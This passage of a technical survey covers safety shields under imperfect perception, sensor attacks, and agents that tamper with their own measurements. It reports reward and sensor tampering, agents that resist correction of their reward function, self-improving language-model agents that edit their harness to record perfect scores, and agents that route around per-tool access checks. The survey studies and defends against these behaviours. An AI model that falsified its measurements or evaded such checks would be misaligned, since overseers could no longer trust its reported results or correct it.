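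The researchers aimed to show that each action the conformal shield permits stays within the risk limit $\lambda$ with at least the probability specified for the prediction set. They did not prove this, because images seen in operation may come from a different distribution than the calibration images.

### How a new policy can undo the calibration

The guarantee of conformal prediction is an average over the states in the calibration data. Suppose the prediction set contains the true state in 99 percent of images taken near the centre line but only 60 percent of those taken near the edge. If 90 percent of the calibration images come from near the centre, the average is 95.1 percent. With the same camera and network, an agent that spends half its time near the edge gets an average of only 79.5 percent.

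The reward can therefore make a shield less reliable even though the shield is calculated without it. For example, if training rewards speed, the aircraft may learn to cut corners and spend more time in states where the network performs badly. The shield also affects which states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in place, recalibrating, and repeating the process. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want.

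Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by measuring the network's errors separately for each state. The network reports "centre" for an aircraft at the left edge at the same rate however often the aircraft goes there, so a new policy does not change the error rate. Fog, a dirty lens or unfamiliar markings would change it. Their method covers such a change only if the new rate stays within the range they calculated from their data.

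This range accounts for the limited number of labelled images. If a network makes no mistakes on 100 images of one state, its error rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 images and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent. States that are rare in the data therefore have wide ranges, which make the shield more cautious in those states.

### Keeping a set of beliefs

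A single image may be ambiguous even when the recent past makes the state fairly clear, so Scarbro and Mangal's shield tracks a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state given all actions and observations so far. The shield has only a range for each error rate, so it keeps the set of all beliefs those ranges allow.

Their small example has two states. Before the next observation, the probability of being in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The system then makes an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. If $b$ is the earlier probability of state 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the probabilities of the observation in the two states, the new probability of state 1 is

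$$b' = \frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1 + (1-b)\,w_2}.$$

The lowest possible value is 0.54, at $b=0.4$, $w_1=0.7$ and $w_2=0.4$. The highest is 0.87, at $b=0.6$, $w_1=0.9$ and $w_2=0.2$. The midpoints of the three ranges give 0.73. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.7. The shield would permit the action if it used the midpoints, but block it if it used the whole set.

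In general, the shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield with exact knowledge of the state would permit it with probability at least $\beta$ under every belief in the set. After a few steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a larger set with a simpler shape. This can block safe actions, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability with which an action that the ordinary shield permits keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least

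$$(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the calculated ranges, for which the designer chooses the confidence level. The guaranteed probability of staying safe falls with every step, much like the bound for perfect perception. In the taxiing test, $\gamma$ was 1, and with $\beta = 0.95$ the method guarantees a 36 percent probability of staying safe for 20 steps. The observed probability was 66 percent in one test and 73 percent in another that used the most harmful error rates the researchers could find within the ranges.

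They compared several shields in four simulated environments, with 200 runs per setting. The table shows two of the environments. In the taxiing environment, the network's outputs are noisy. In the grid, a robot has to avoid obstacles using sensors that distinguish only three kinds of observation across 50 states. The figures for each shield use the threshold $\beta$ that gave the fewest failures.

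| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | about 1–2% | about 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Set of beliefs, approximated by sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |

Considering the whole set of beliefs led to fewer failures than considering a single belief, but about a quarter of taxiing runs still failed. These results probably look better than they should, because the threshold was the best of nine, and picking the best favours lucky results. In the taxiing test, the failure rate for the set of beliefs was 43.5 percent at $\beta = 0.85$, 25.5 percent at 0.90 and 34 percent at 0.95. A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so the low rate at 0.90 is probably partly luck.

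In the other two environments, the extra work brought little benefit. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the observations almost revealed the state, and every shield that could run completed 97 to 99 percent of runs. The last environment, in which a vehicle must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, was too large for the full method. A shield that used only the latest observation completed about 97 percent of runs there, while the shields that used past observations could avoid all failures only by getting stuck much more often. The full method is 100 to 100,000 times slower than the sampled version.

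Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on the taxiing task, using the simulated perception data from the earlier study. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. The set of beliefs failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. When they instead chose the settings that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25 percent and the single belief 38 percent. The comparison assumed that the calibration data matched operating conditions, so it did not test the advantage they designed the new method to have.

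The belief shields are also limited by their assumption that, once the state is known, each observation is independent of the last. Suppose the network misreads an aircraft at the left edge as being on the centre line one time in ten. Under this assumption, five such mistakes in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the shield would count five reports of "centre" as strong evidence. But if glare lasting several seconds causes the mistakes, the probability could be close to one in ten, and the shield would assign a high probability to the wrong state.

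### Sensors that can report anything

A broken or hijacked sensor may have no maximum error and no stable error rate. The usual defence is redundancy. If two distance sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. With three, the filter can use the median reading and tolerate any error in one of them.

If one of three sensors is faulty, the median is either a good reading or lies between the two good ones, so it is no further off than the worse of them. For example, if the sensors show 8.4, 8.6 and 30 metres, the median is 8.6, while the average is 15.7. With three sensors in the braking example, two of them accurate to within 0.5 metres, the filter would always brake in time, however wrong the third one was. But if two of the three are faulty, the median can be badly wrong. In general, a median needs at least $2s+1$ sensors to withstand $s$ faulty ones.

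Most systems have sensors that measure different things, such as position and speed, so the filter cannot take the median of their readings. But it can use the laws of motion to check whether the readings are consistent with each other. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for recovering a system's state when its dynamics are linear and its measurements have no noise. A system is *observable* from a set of sensors if their readings over time, together with the known actions, determine its state. When up to $s$ sensors may report anything, the filter can still recover the true state if the system remains observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

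The number is $2s$ because two states that fit the data can each contradict a different set of up to $s$ sensors. Together they contradict at most $2s$ sensors, so the remaining sensors are consistent with both. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. The simplest case is three position sensors with one possible fault, since the readings from any one of them over time can determine both position and speed.

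If the system is guaranteed to stay observable only when at most $s$ sensors are removed, several states may fit the readings, but their number is finite. A filter can then choose an action that is safe in all of these states. The direct method checks every group of sensors that might be intact, which quickly becomes slow as the number of sensors grows. With 11 sensors, of which 5 may be faulty, there are 462 such groups.

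Tan and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut. They split the system's motion into independent components, find the worst plausible value for each, and add these up. The worst values may not be possible all at once, so the filter intervenes more than necessary. They simulated an unstable system with 11 sensors, 5 of them compromised, in which each component was visible to only 9 sensors. A majority vote could have picked the wrong state, since 5 of those 9 might be compromised. Without a filter the system left its safe region, while both the direct method and the shortcut kept it inside.

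### A drone with a corrupted position reading

Real sensors also have noise, which Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, added to the analysis. Their filter considers each group of sensors that might be intact and looks for a state that explains the group's recent readings to within the known noise limit. If there is one, the filter keeps that state with a margin around it. It then picks the action $u$ closest to the proposed one that satisfies

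$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-c)\,h(x)$$

for every state $x$ within those margins, where $x_{\text{next}}$ is the state one step after taking $u$ from $x$, and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is a barrier condition for a system that moves in steps, and it lets $h$ shrink by at most a fixed fraction each time.

The researchers tested the filter on a drone that had to stay inside a square while visiting points near its corners. The drone had two readings for each of its two horizontal positions and two horizontal speeds. They corrupted one position reading by fixing it at a constant value, adding random noise, scaling it down, or shifting it by a constant amount. In each test they flew the drone with an ordinary safety filter, corrupted the reading, and then switched to the new filter.

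In simulation, the drone with the ordinary filter left the square when the reading was constant or scaled, but stayed inside with the noise and a small shift. On the real drone, a larger shift also sent it out of the square. With the new filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there in every case. With the constant and scaled readings, it went back to its normal route rather than simply stopping.

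With the large shift, the drone kept further from one side of the square than it needed to, probably because two different positions fitted its motion equally well and the filter had to keep both inside the boundary. A second reading was enough to keep the drone safe even though the filter could not determine the drone's position.

The hardware test was easier than a real sensor failure would be. The drone carried two separate sets of sensors, but the test used an exact copy of the first set's readings as the second. The intact readings therefore never differed from the others for ordinary reasons, such as two GPS receivers giving slightly different positions.

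The safety proof also assumes that the filter always has a permitted action. Tan and colleagues say that this is hard to verify, and that some corrupted readings leave no action that is certain to be safe. In their tests, the drone received a command to hover in such cases, which is a sensible fallback inside a fixed boundary but would not help against an approaching aircraft.

### Choosing which sensors to disbelieve

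Discarding some of the explanations can also resolve such a deadlock. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of possible faults, each affecting a known group of sensors. For every fault, its system keeps a separate state estimate that ignores the affected sensors, and it looks for an action that is safe under all the estimates.

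If there is none, the system compares the estimates in pairs. When two differ by more than a set amount, it consults a third estimate that ignores the sensors affected by either fault. It drops any estimate that is far from the third, because that estimate probably relies on a faulty sensor. With 10 possible faults, this takes 10 estimates plus 45 more for the comparisons. Much like the condition of removing $2s$ sensors, the method requires the remaining sensors to be good enough after the sensors affected by any two faults are removed. In tests with a mobile robot and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, the method kept both systems safe where an earlier neural barrier function failed. Its guarantee does not cover faults missing from the list.

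Even that approach needs some intact sensors. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) considers the case in which every sensor may be corrupted and the only protection is an alarm that sounds when readings differ too much from a model's predictions. A safety margin designed for ordinary noise may then be too small, even if the alarm does not sound. The paper derives a condition under which the ordinary margin is still large enough. Engineers can check this condition before the system goes into operation, without knowing how the readings might be corrupted.

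The condition can hold only if the system is stable without feedback from the corrupted sensors. It also rarely holds if engineers set the alarm threshold so high that ordinary noise never triggers an alarm, so they may have to accept some false alarms. They could instead use a larger safety margin, or make the state estimate rely more on the model and less on the sensors, which usually makes the estimate less accurate when nothing is wrong.

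### Failures that all sensors share

Adding sensors helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of three sensors independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty during a trip, the chance that two or more fail, making their median reading unreliable, is about 3 in 10,000. An additional 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that affects all three, such as fog or a faulty software update, raises the total risk to about 13 in 10,000. The shared event accounts for more than three quarters of that total, and more sensors of the same type would not reduce the risk it poses.

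A shared cause can also undermine the guarantees for $s$ faulty sensors, because it can make more than $s$ sensors fail at once. Three cameras whose images go through the same neural network may all miss the same unusual object. A camera, a radar and a laser scanner are less likely to all miss it, although they could still share a power supply or a computer. The test drone's two sets of sensors each had their own GPS receiver, but a loss of GPS signals would have affected both.

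On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down repeatedly, although the actual angle was not too high. The committee listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false angle-of-attack reading, killing 157 people.

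The redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. Comparing two sensors cannot show which reading is right, but disabling MCAS is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A filter that prevents collisions should stay on when its sensors disagree, and the vehicle should act on the shorter of the two distances, or slow down and stop.

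## Measurements that the agent itself can influence

Planning or training can also produce sensor errors if the agent can affect a sensor and would earn more reward if it showed less danger. A safety margin based on how the sensor behaved before may then be far too small.

### What a false reading is worth

Let $V(d)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve when its expected total cost must not exceed $d$. Suppose the agent can make the measured cost lower than the true cost by $\delta$. The check compares the measured cost with $d$, so a policy passes as long as its true cost is at most $d+\delta$. For a small $\delta$, the agent gains about

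$$V(d+\delta) - V(d) \approx V'(d)\,\delta.$$

The slope $V'(d)$ is the value of loosening the constraint by one unit, which economists call its *shadow price*. The shadow price is a standard result in optimisation, but its application to tampering here is an illustration, not a published finding.

For example, a warehouse robot is allowed to spend an average of 5 seconds per shift within a metre of people. Each extra second would let it take shorter routes and earn 3 more points. By turning its camera away at the right moments, it can cut the recorded time by 0.2 seconds. It can then spend 0.2 seconds longer near people and still pass the check, which earns it $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ points. If it loses 0.1 points to the time spent turning the camera, its net gain is 0.5 points.

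For larger values of $\delta$, the formula gives an upper limit, because an agent can choose at random between policies and so each extra unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the one before. If designers train with an adjustable penalty and training converges, the penalty weight $\lambda$ settles near $V'(d)$, which gives them an estimate of the incentive without a separate calculation.

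If the agent's best policy would stay below the limit anyway, the constraint does not bind, $V'(d)$ is zero, and the agent gains nothing from a false reading. It also has no incentive to cause one if it cannot reach the sensors, or if it does not use their readings to plan or learn, like the robot arms with fixed programmes in the first section. But a new reward for speed can make a loose limit bind. And if a developer keeps the fastest of several fixed programmes that pass the check, the choice depends on the sensor readings and can favour a programme that makes them false.

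The formula describes an ideal agent, and a real learner may tamper far more than is worthwhile. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three simulated needs, such as the need to see new views. The reward for relieving needs could not exceed 0.75 per run. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all the needs to zero.

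The best policy uses this action once or twice and still reaches the goal. In a simplified version of the task, the action adds at most 0.048 to the best return. Yet agents with the action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the agents that failed were still acting almost at random at the end of training.

In the setting that Metoyer tested, a penalty of 0.1 for each use restored performance on the task in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20 runs. The agents were tampering with a reward, so these numbers may not apply to safety checks. They do show that a small value of $V'(d)\,\delta$ does not guarantee that tampering will be rare.

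### Remedies for tampered inputs

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem for the inputs of a reward function. They write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ describes how the sensor readings depend on it. Some changes in $\Theta_t$ are normal, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing $\Theta_t$ outside the range the designers intended, as Osei's cleaning robot did when it hid dirt under a rug.

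In the paper's main example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also collect small pictures of diamonds and tape them to its camera. It earns the most by covering its whole view with pictures and then looking at the goal area.

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs the camera to navigate. It loses this reason if the reward function has its own camera. Designers of safety checks therefore face a trade-off, since separate sensors are harder for the agent to reach, but an agent that does reach them can block them and still navigate.

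Everitt and colleagues propose, as one remedy, basing the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function can then give no reward to an agent that has collected fake diamonds. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the function in their argument rewards the agent for following that policy, and a designer who knew the policy could install it directly.

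A safety check that records the robot's actions can treat a reading of "no one nearby" as unreliable if the robot has just turned the camera. To build such a check, the designer needs to know which actions can affect the sensor.

Another remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still predict what it would see after removing the picture, so its belief can include the real position of the diamonds. A check could also calculate the cost from the belief rather than the latest reading. A robot that turned its camera away from a worker would still believe the worker was there.

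The check works only if it interprets the agent's belief correctly. One model might store 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store it as (0.1, 0.9), so the same check would give opposite results for the same belief. The belief is also part of the agent that the check is supposed to constrain, so if training rewards beliefs that look safe, the agent may learn to hold inaccurate ones.

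Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that tamper with the reward function. Their main remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that replacing the function later brings no benefit. A constrained agent could likewise judge its plans by its current rule and limit. This would protect the rule but not the readings, because a plan to cover the camera also lowers the cost under the current rule. Some such agents would also try to stop their designers from correcting the reward function, since a future version with a different function would no longer pursue the current goal.

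Another proposal is to use the reward function that people would have taught the agent if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This could help an agent learn what counts as a constraint violation without influencing its teachers. The method cannot replace the sensors, because the cost has to reflect what the agent actually did.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* implements the idea of judging changes by current values. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If these estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true returns of both copies, accepting an experience lowers the true return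 by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving it out. The bound applies to each experience separately, so many small losses could still add up.

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots. One robot earned a false bonus when hard impacts overloaded its motion sensor. The method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners hacked their rewards. However, it can only protect an estimate that is already undistorted, so it needs initial data without hacks. In one task, stepping into a bucket made every tomato plant appear watered, and the researchers had to supply a model of the environment without this illusion.

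### Why readings alone cannot settle the question

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some assumption about how rewards are corrupted is unavoidable. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sees a reward that may differ from it. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so it sees the highest possible reward.

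For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over $t$ steps, its true returns in the two worlds add up to $t$, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, it might be in a world where the cakes are worthless and the reward for showering is real.

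The paper measures performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its world would. It proves that if every kind of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The same argument applies to costs, so a low measured cost is no evidence of safety without some assumption about which readings are accurate.

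Even strong assumptions may not be enough for an agent to do well. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes, and that many states have high rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupt, they construct worlds in which the average regret per step still approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1. This is true even of an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the rewards it observes only as evidence of it. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a corrupt reading.

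The solution is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most $q$ states give corrupt readings, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be reliable, or by taking the majority reading from more than $2q$ states, as is done with faulty sensors.

For a constraint, this suggests measuring the danger near a robot from places the robot does not control. The result assumes that the corruption depends on where the observer is and not on what it observes. If a robot alters the software of its own camera, the camera becomes unreliable from every viewpoint. An agent that benefits from a false reading also has no reason to look for evidence against it, so the designer should choose the viewpoints.

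Without such viewpoints, the agent can choose at random among the states with high observed reward, a form of quantilisation. This limits the damage if corrupt states are rare. Under the same favourable assumptions, the average regret is at most 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt.

### More sensors and better-protected sensors

Extra sensors can make an agent lose more by tampering than it gains. The warehouse robot might gain 0.6 points from a false reading but lose 0.1 for each sensor it misleads. If the check takes the median of three sensors, the robot has to mislead two of them and loses only 0.2 points. With 13 sensors, it has to mislead seven and loses 0.7 points, which is more than it gains. If the check instead uses whichever sensor shows the most danger, the robot has to mislead all of them, so seven sensors are enough.

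This calculation may overstate the total penalty for tampering with several sensors, because one action could affect all their readings. The robot could cut a shared cable, for example, or change the file in which the software stores the readings. It would also lose points only once for a lasting change, such as a bent camera mount, but gain 0.6 points every shift. Designers can respond by using different kinds of sensors with separate connections and inspecting them between shifts.

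The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on controlling advanced AI, considers hardening sensors until tampering with them is more difficult than doing the task. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why this may fail. If a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, an AI system that took control of the data centre could rewrite the readings. Improving the sensors step by step could also hide the problem, because the system may work well for a long time and then fail suddenly when it finds a way to falsify their readings. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolation or encryption to hold up against increasingly capable agents.

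ARC replies that the sensors only have to provide enough evidence to decide whether a record might be the result of tampering, not prove that everything is fine, and that the people judging the record can be very cautious. It adds that other AI systems can help find weaknesses in the sensors, and that it may be enough to protect the sensors so well that an agent could deceive them only on purpose. A monitor would then have to recognise deliberate tampering, which might be easier than recognising every false reading, although ARC considers recognising deliberate tampering the harder step of the plan.

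Arms control offers a practical example, because a country that hosts an inspection has a motive to alter the inspectors' equipment. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for radiation detectors. While inspectors still trust the detector, they run it through a random series of settings and record the results. Later they repeat the series, and unexpected differences suggest that someone has changed the equipment. The first recording must be made before any tampering, and inspectors cannot fully trust a new one made after the detector has left their control. The test also checks only the detector, so it would not expose a convincing fake placed in front of it.

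### The staged diamond

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owner judges the result from camera images. The images look the same whether the diamond is still there or a thief has taken it and made the cameras show a false picture. The owner could add more sensors, but a sufficiently good deception would defeat those too.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests examining why the readings come out as they do. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows. Researchers would start with cases in which nobody has tampered, and find the normal reason why a model predicts images of a diamond. They would then test whether the same reason applies in a new case. The images normally agree because they all show one real diamond, but that reason would not apply if someone had designed them to agree.

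This assumes that an efficient test can tell the two reasons apart. ARC uses an example from number theory to show how this assumption could fail. The *Fermat test* checks whether a number $n$ is likely to be prime. It picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. A prime passes for every $a$, and most other numbers fail for most values of $a$. For example, $341 = 11 \times 31$ passes for $a=2$ but fails for $a=3$.

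*Carmichael numbers* pass for every $a$ although they are not prime. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because no prime factor is repeated and because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor. A prime passes more simply, because its only prime factor is itself.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to images that show the diamond, a prime to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing large numbers at random would hardly ever find one. But a search with an added requirement can find them reliably. If we ask for a number above 3 that passes for every $a$ and is divisible by 3, every answer will be a Carmichael number, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, an agent that searches for plans with good readings and high reward may find mostly plans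 that involve tampering.

The *Rabin–Miller test* improves on the Fermat test by also looking at smaller powers. When divided by 561, $2^{280}$ leaves the remainder 1 and $2^{140}$ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, $2^{140}$ would have to leave 1 or 560, because its square, $2^{280}$, leaves 1. So 561 is not prime. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found good tests of this kind in the 1970s. Similarly, training might produce a model that predicts sensor readings very well without also providing a way to tell a real diamond from a staged one.

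The post's author knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient test can tell them apart. Even so, the author sees only about a 20 percent chance that a general theorem saying such a test always exists is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If some kinds of tampering had no efficient test, asking the model whether it had tampered would not help either, because training could not teach it to tell the difference.

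### Detecting tampering from the model's internal state

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets of texts, each text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the *untrusted* part, sometimes all the measurements indicate success even though the outcome did not occur. The task is to recognise these false successes without any correct labels for the untrusted part.

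In the simplest dataset, each text is a short program that represents a vault as a list containing a diamond. One program removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. The measurements of hardness, shine and contents then all indicate that the diamond is still there, even though it is gone.

The researchers trained small language models to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using these models to detect tampering. The most successful method overall was a probe trained on cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. They also trained another probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, hoping that false successes would look more unusual than real ones.

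Each method was evaluated by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a random real success a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The numbers in the table instead measure how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Result for detecting tampering |
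|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transactions | 0.91 | Three methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features of a rewritten text | 0.75 | Two methods beat the baselines |
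| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its test results | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The paper's text says that no method came close to a probe trained on the correct labels for the diamond dataset, but its summary says that four did. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no model was trying to avoid detection. The best method depends on evidence left by failed tampering attempts, and a careful agent might leave very little. Two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, contain no strong evidence of this kind.

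Later results have been mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly for some named people and to use a faulty rule for others. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify the faulty rule on harder questions. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, scores for questions outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

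An earlier version of this test used only two names, and detectors could do well by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, most tasks became harder. Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining them may add little.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better scores with a method that does not examine a model's activations. They make many small changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still supports the answer in question and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the answer probably comes from the same mechanism as the trusted behaviour.

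The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of *backdoor* (a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour) in language models, including models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a backdoor has to rely on parameters that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. They did not test measurement tampering, which may be harder to detect this way because an agent that deceives a camera may use the same knowledge of cameras and the same planning skills as an agent that does its job.

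The strongest objection to reading a model's internal state is that there may be no efficient way to tell the two cases apart, as in the Carmichael numbers example. ARC replies that a model that tampers successfully probably has a detailed understanding of the sensors and what they measure. It would be strange if such a model contained no usable information about whether the diamond was there. Researchers could look for this understanding and treat its absence as a warning.

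A more immediate difficulty is that nobody can yet reliably identify the separate mechanisms in a large network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a detector may need only to recognise an unusual mechanism, without fully explaining each one. But it notes that a widely used approach identifies active internal features, not the mechanisms at work. In its research overview, ARC lists detecting unusual mechanisms as an optional part of its plan.

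### Agents that change how their results are recorded

Tampering now occurs outside constructed examples. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies language-model agents that repeatedly rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs the model, scores its results and decides which version to keep. The harness is also the sensor, so these agents can alter their own measurements. In one example, most of a change to the harness was harmless, but two lines replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saved the result.

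To test whether other language models could find such changes, the researchers inserted harmful edits into real changes and paired each with a harmless edit in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, classified 90.4 percent of the cases correctly. A much cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, reached 89.6 percent. When it had to find the edits itself, it found 75 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones.

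Wang and colleagues then used GPT 5.6 Luna to audit published runs of five systems. The model flagged tampering in 18 percent of self-improvement rounds for AFlow, 30 percent for ScientistOne, 63 percent for DGM, 74 percent for HyperAgents and 85 percent for ADAS. The tampering often persisted in the line of versions that led to the best agent, so selection for high scores did not remove it.

These rates are uncertain because they rest on the auditor's judgement, and the real runs have no verified labels. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the auditor independently flagged each with a probability of 6.3 percent, it would wrongly report tampering in 48 percent of such rounds. Ordinary edits may be easier to recognise as harmless than the matched ones in the test, which would make false alarms rarer. The researchers' definition is also broader than measurement tampering, because it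 includes edits that exceed the agent's permissions or leave out required parts of a test.

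## Checks on the commands and access of language-model agents

Apart from the text they write, language-model agents affect the world through requests to read or write a file, run a program or send data over a network. For example, an agent can rewrite its own harness only if some program carries out its request to change the harness file. A check can therefore examine each request before a program carries it out, instead of estimating the state of the world.

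*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from companies and universities, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component. The model may request a harmful action because it has read hostile text, made a mistake or learned to hack its reward. Software outside the model should block prohibited actions whatever the cause, much as an operating system limits what any program can do.

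### One command through a reference monitor

A *reference monitor* is a program outside the agent that every command must pass through and that the agent cannot alter. For example, an agent that prepares a company's accounts might ask to send a salary file to an outside address. The monitor suspends the command, works out what it would change, and compares the result with a *policy*, a set of rules from the user or an administrator. If the policy allows salary files to go to only two addresses and this is not one of them, the monitor refuses the command and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the command runs and the monitor updates its record of the system for the next check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calls this the intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. The monitor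 should log every command and decision where the agent cannot edit them.

In 1972, James Anderson set out three requirements for a monitor that checks programs' commands. No command may bypass it, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules in an agent's prompt meet none of these requirements. The model can fail to follow a written rule, other text can override it, and nobody can prove how the model will interpret it. Of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, they found that 11 had an agent equivalent with comparable protection and 65 had no equivalent. In experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they found that access checks covered individual tools instead of the whole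 agent. When a check blocked one tool from writing a file, the agent could still write it with another.

### Holding a command until its purpose is clearer

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the whole agent. The monitor receives the same kinds of file and network operations whether the agent uses a tool or runs a script it wrote itself, so it works with any agent without changes to the agent's software.

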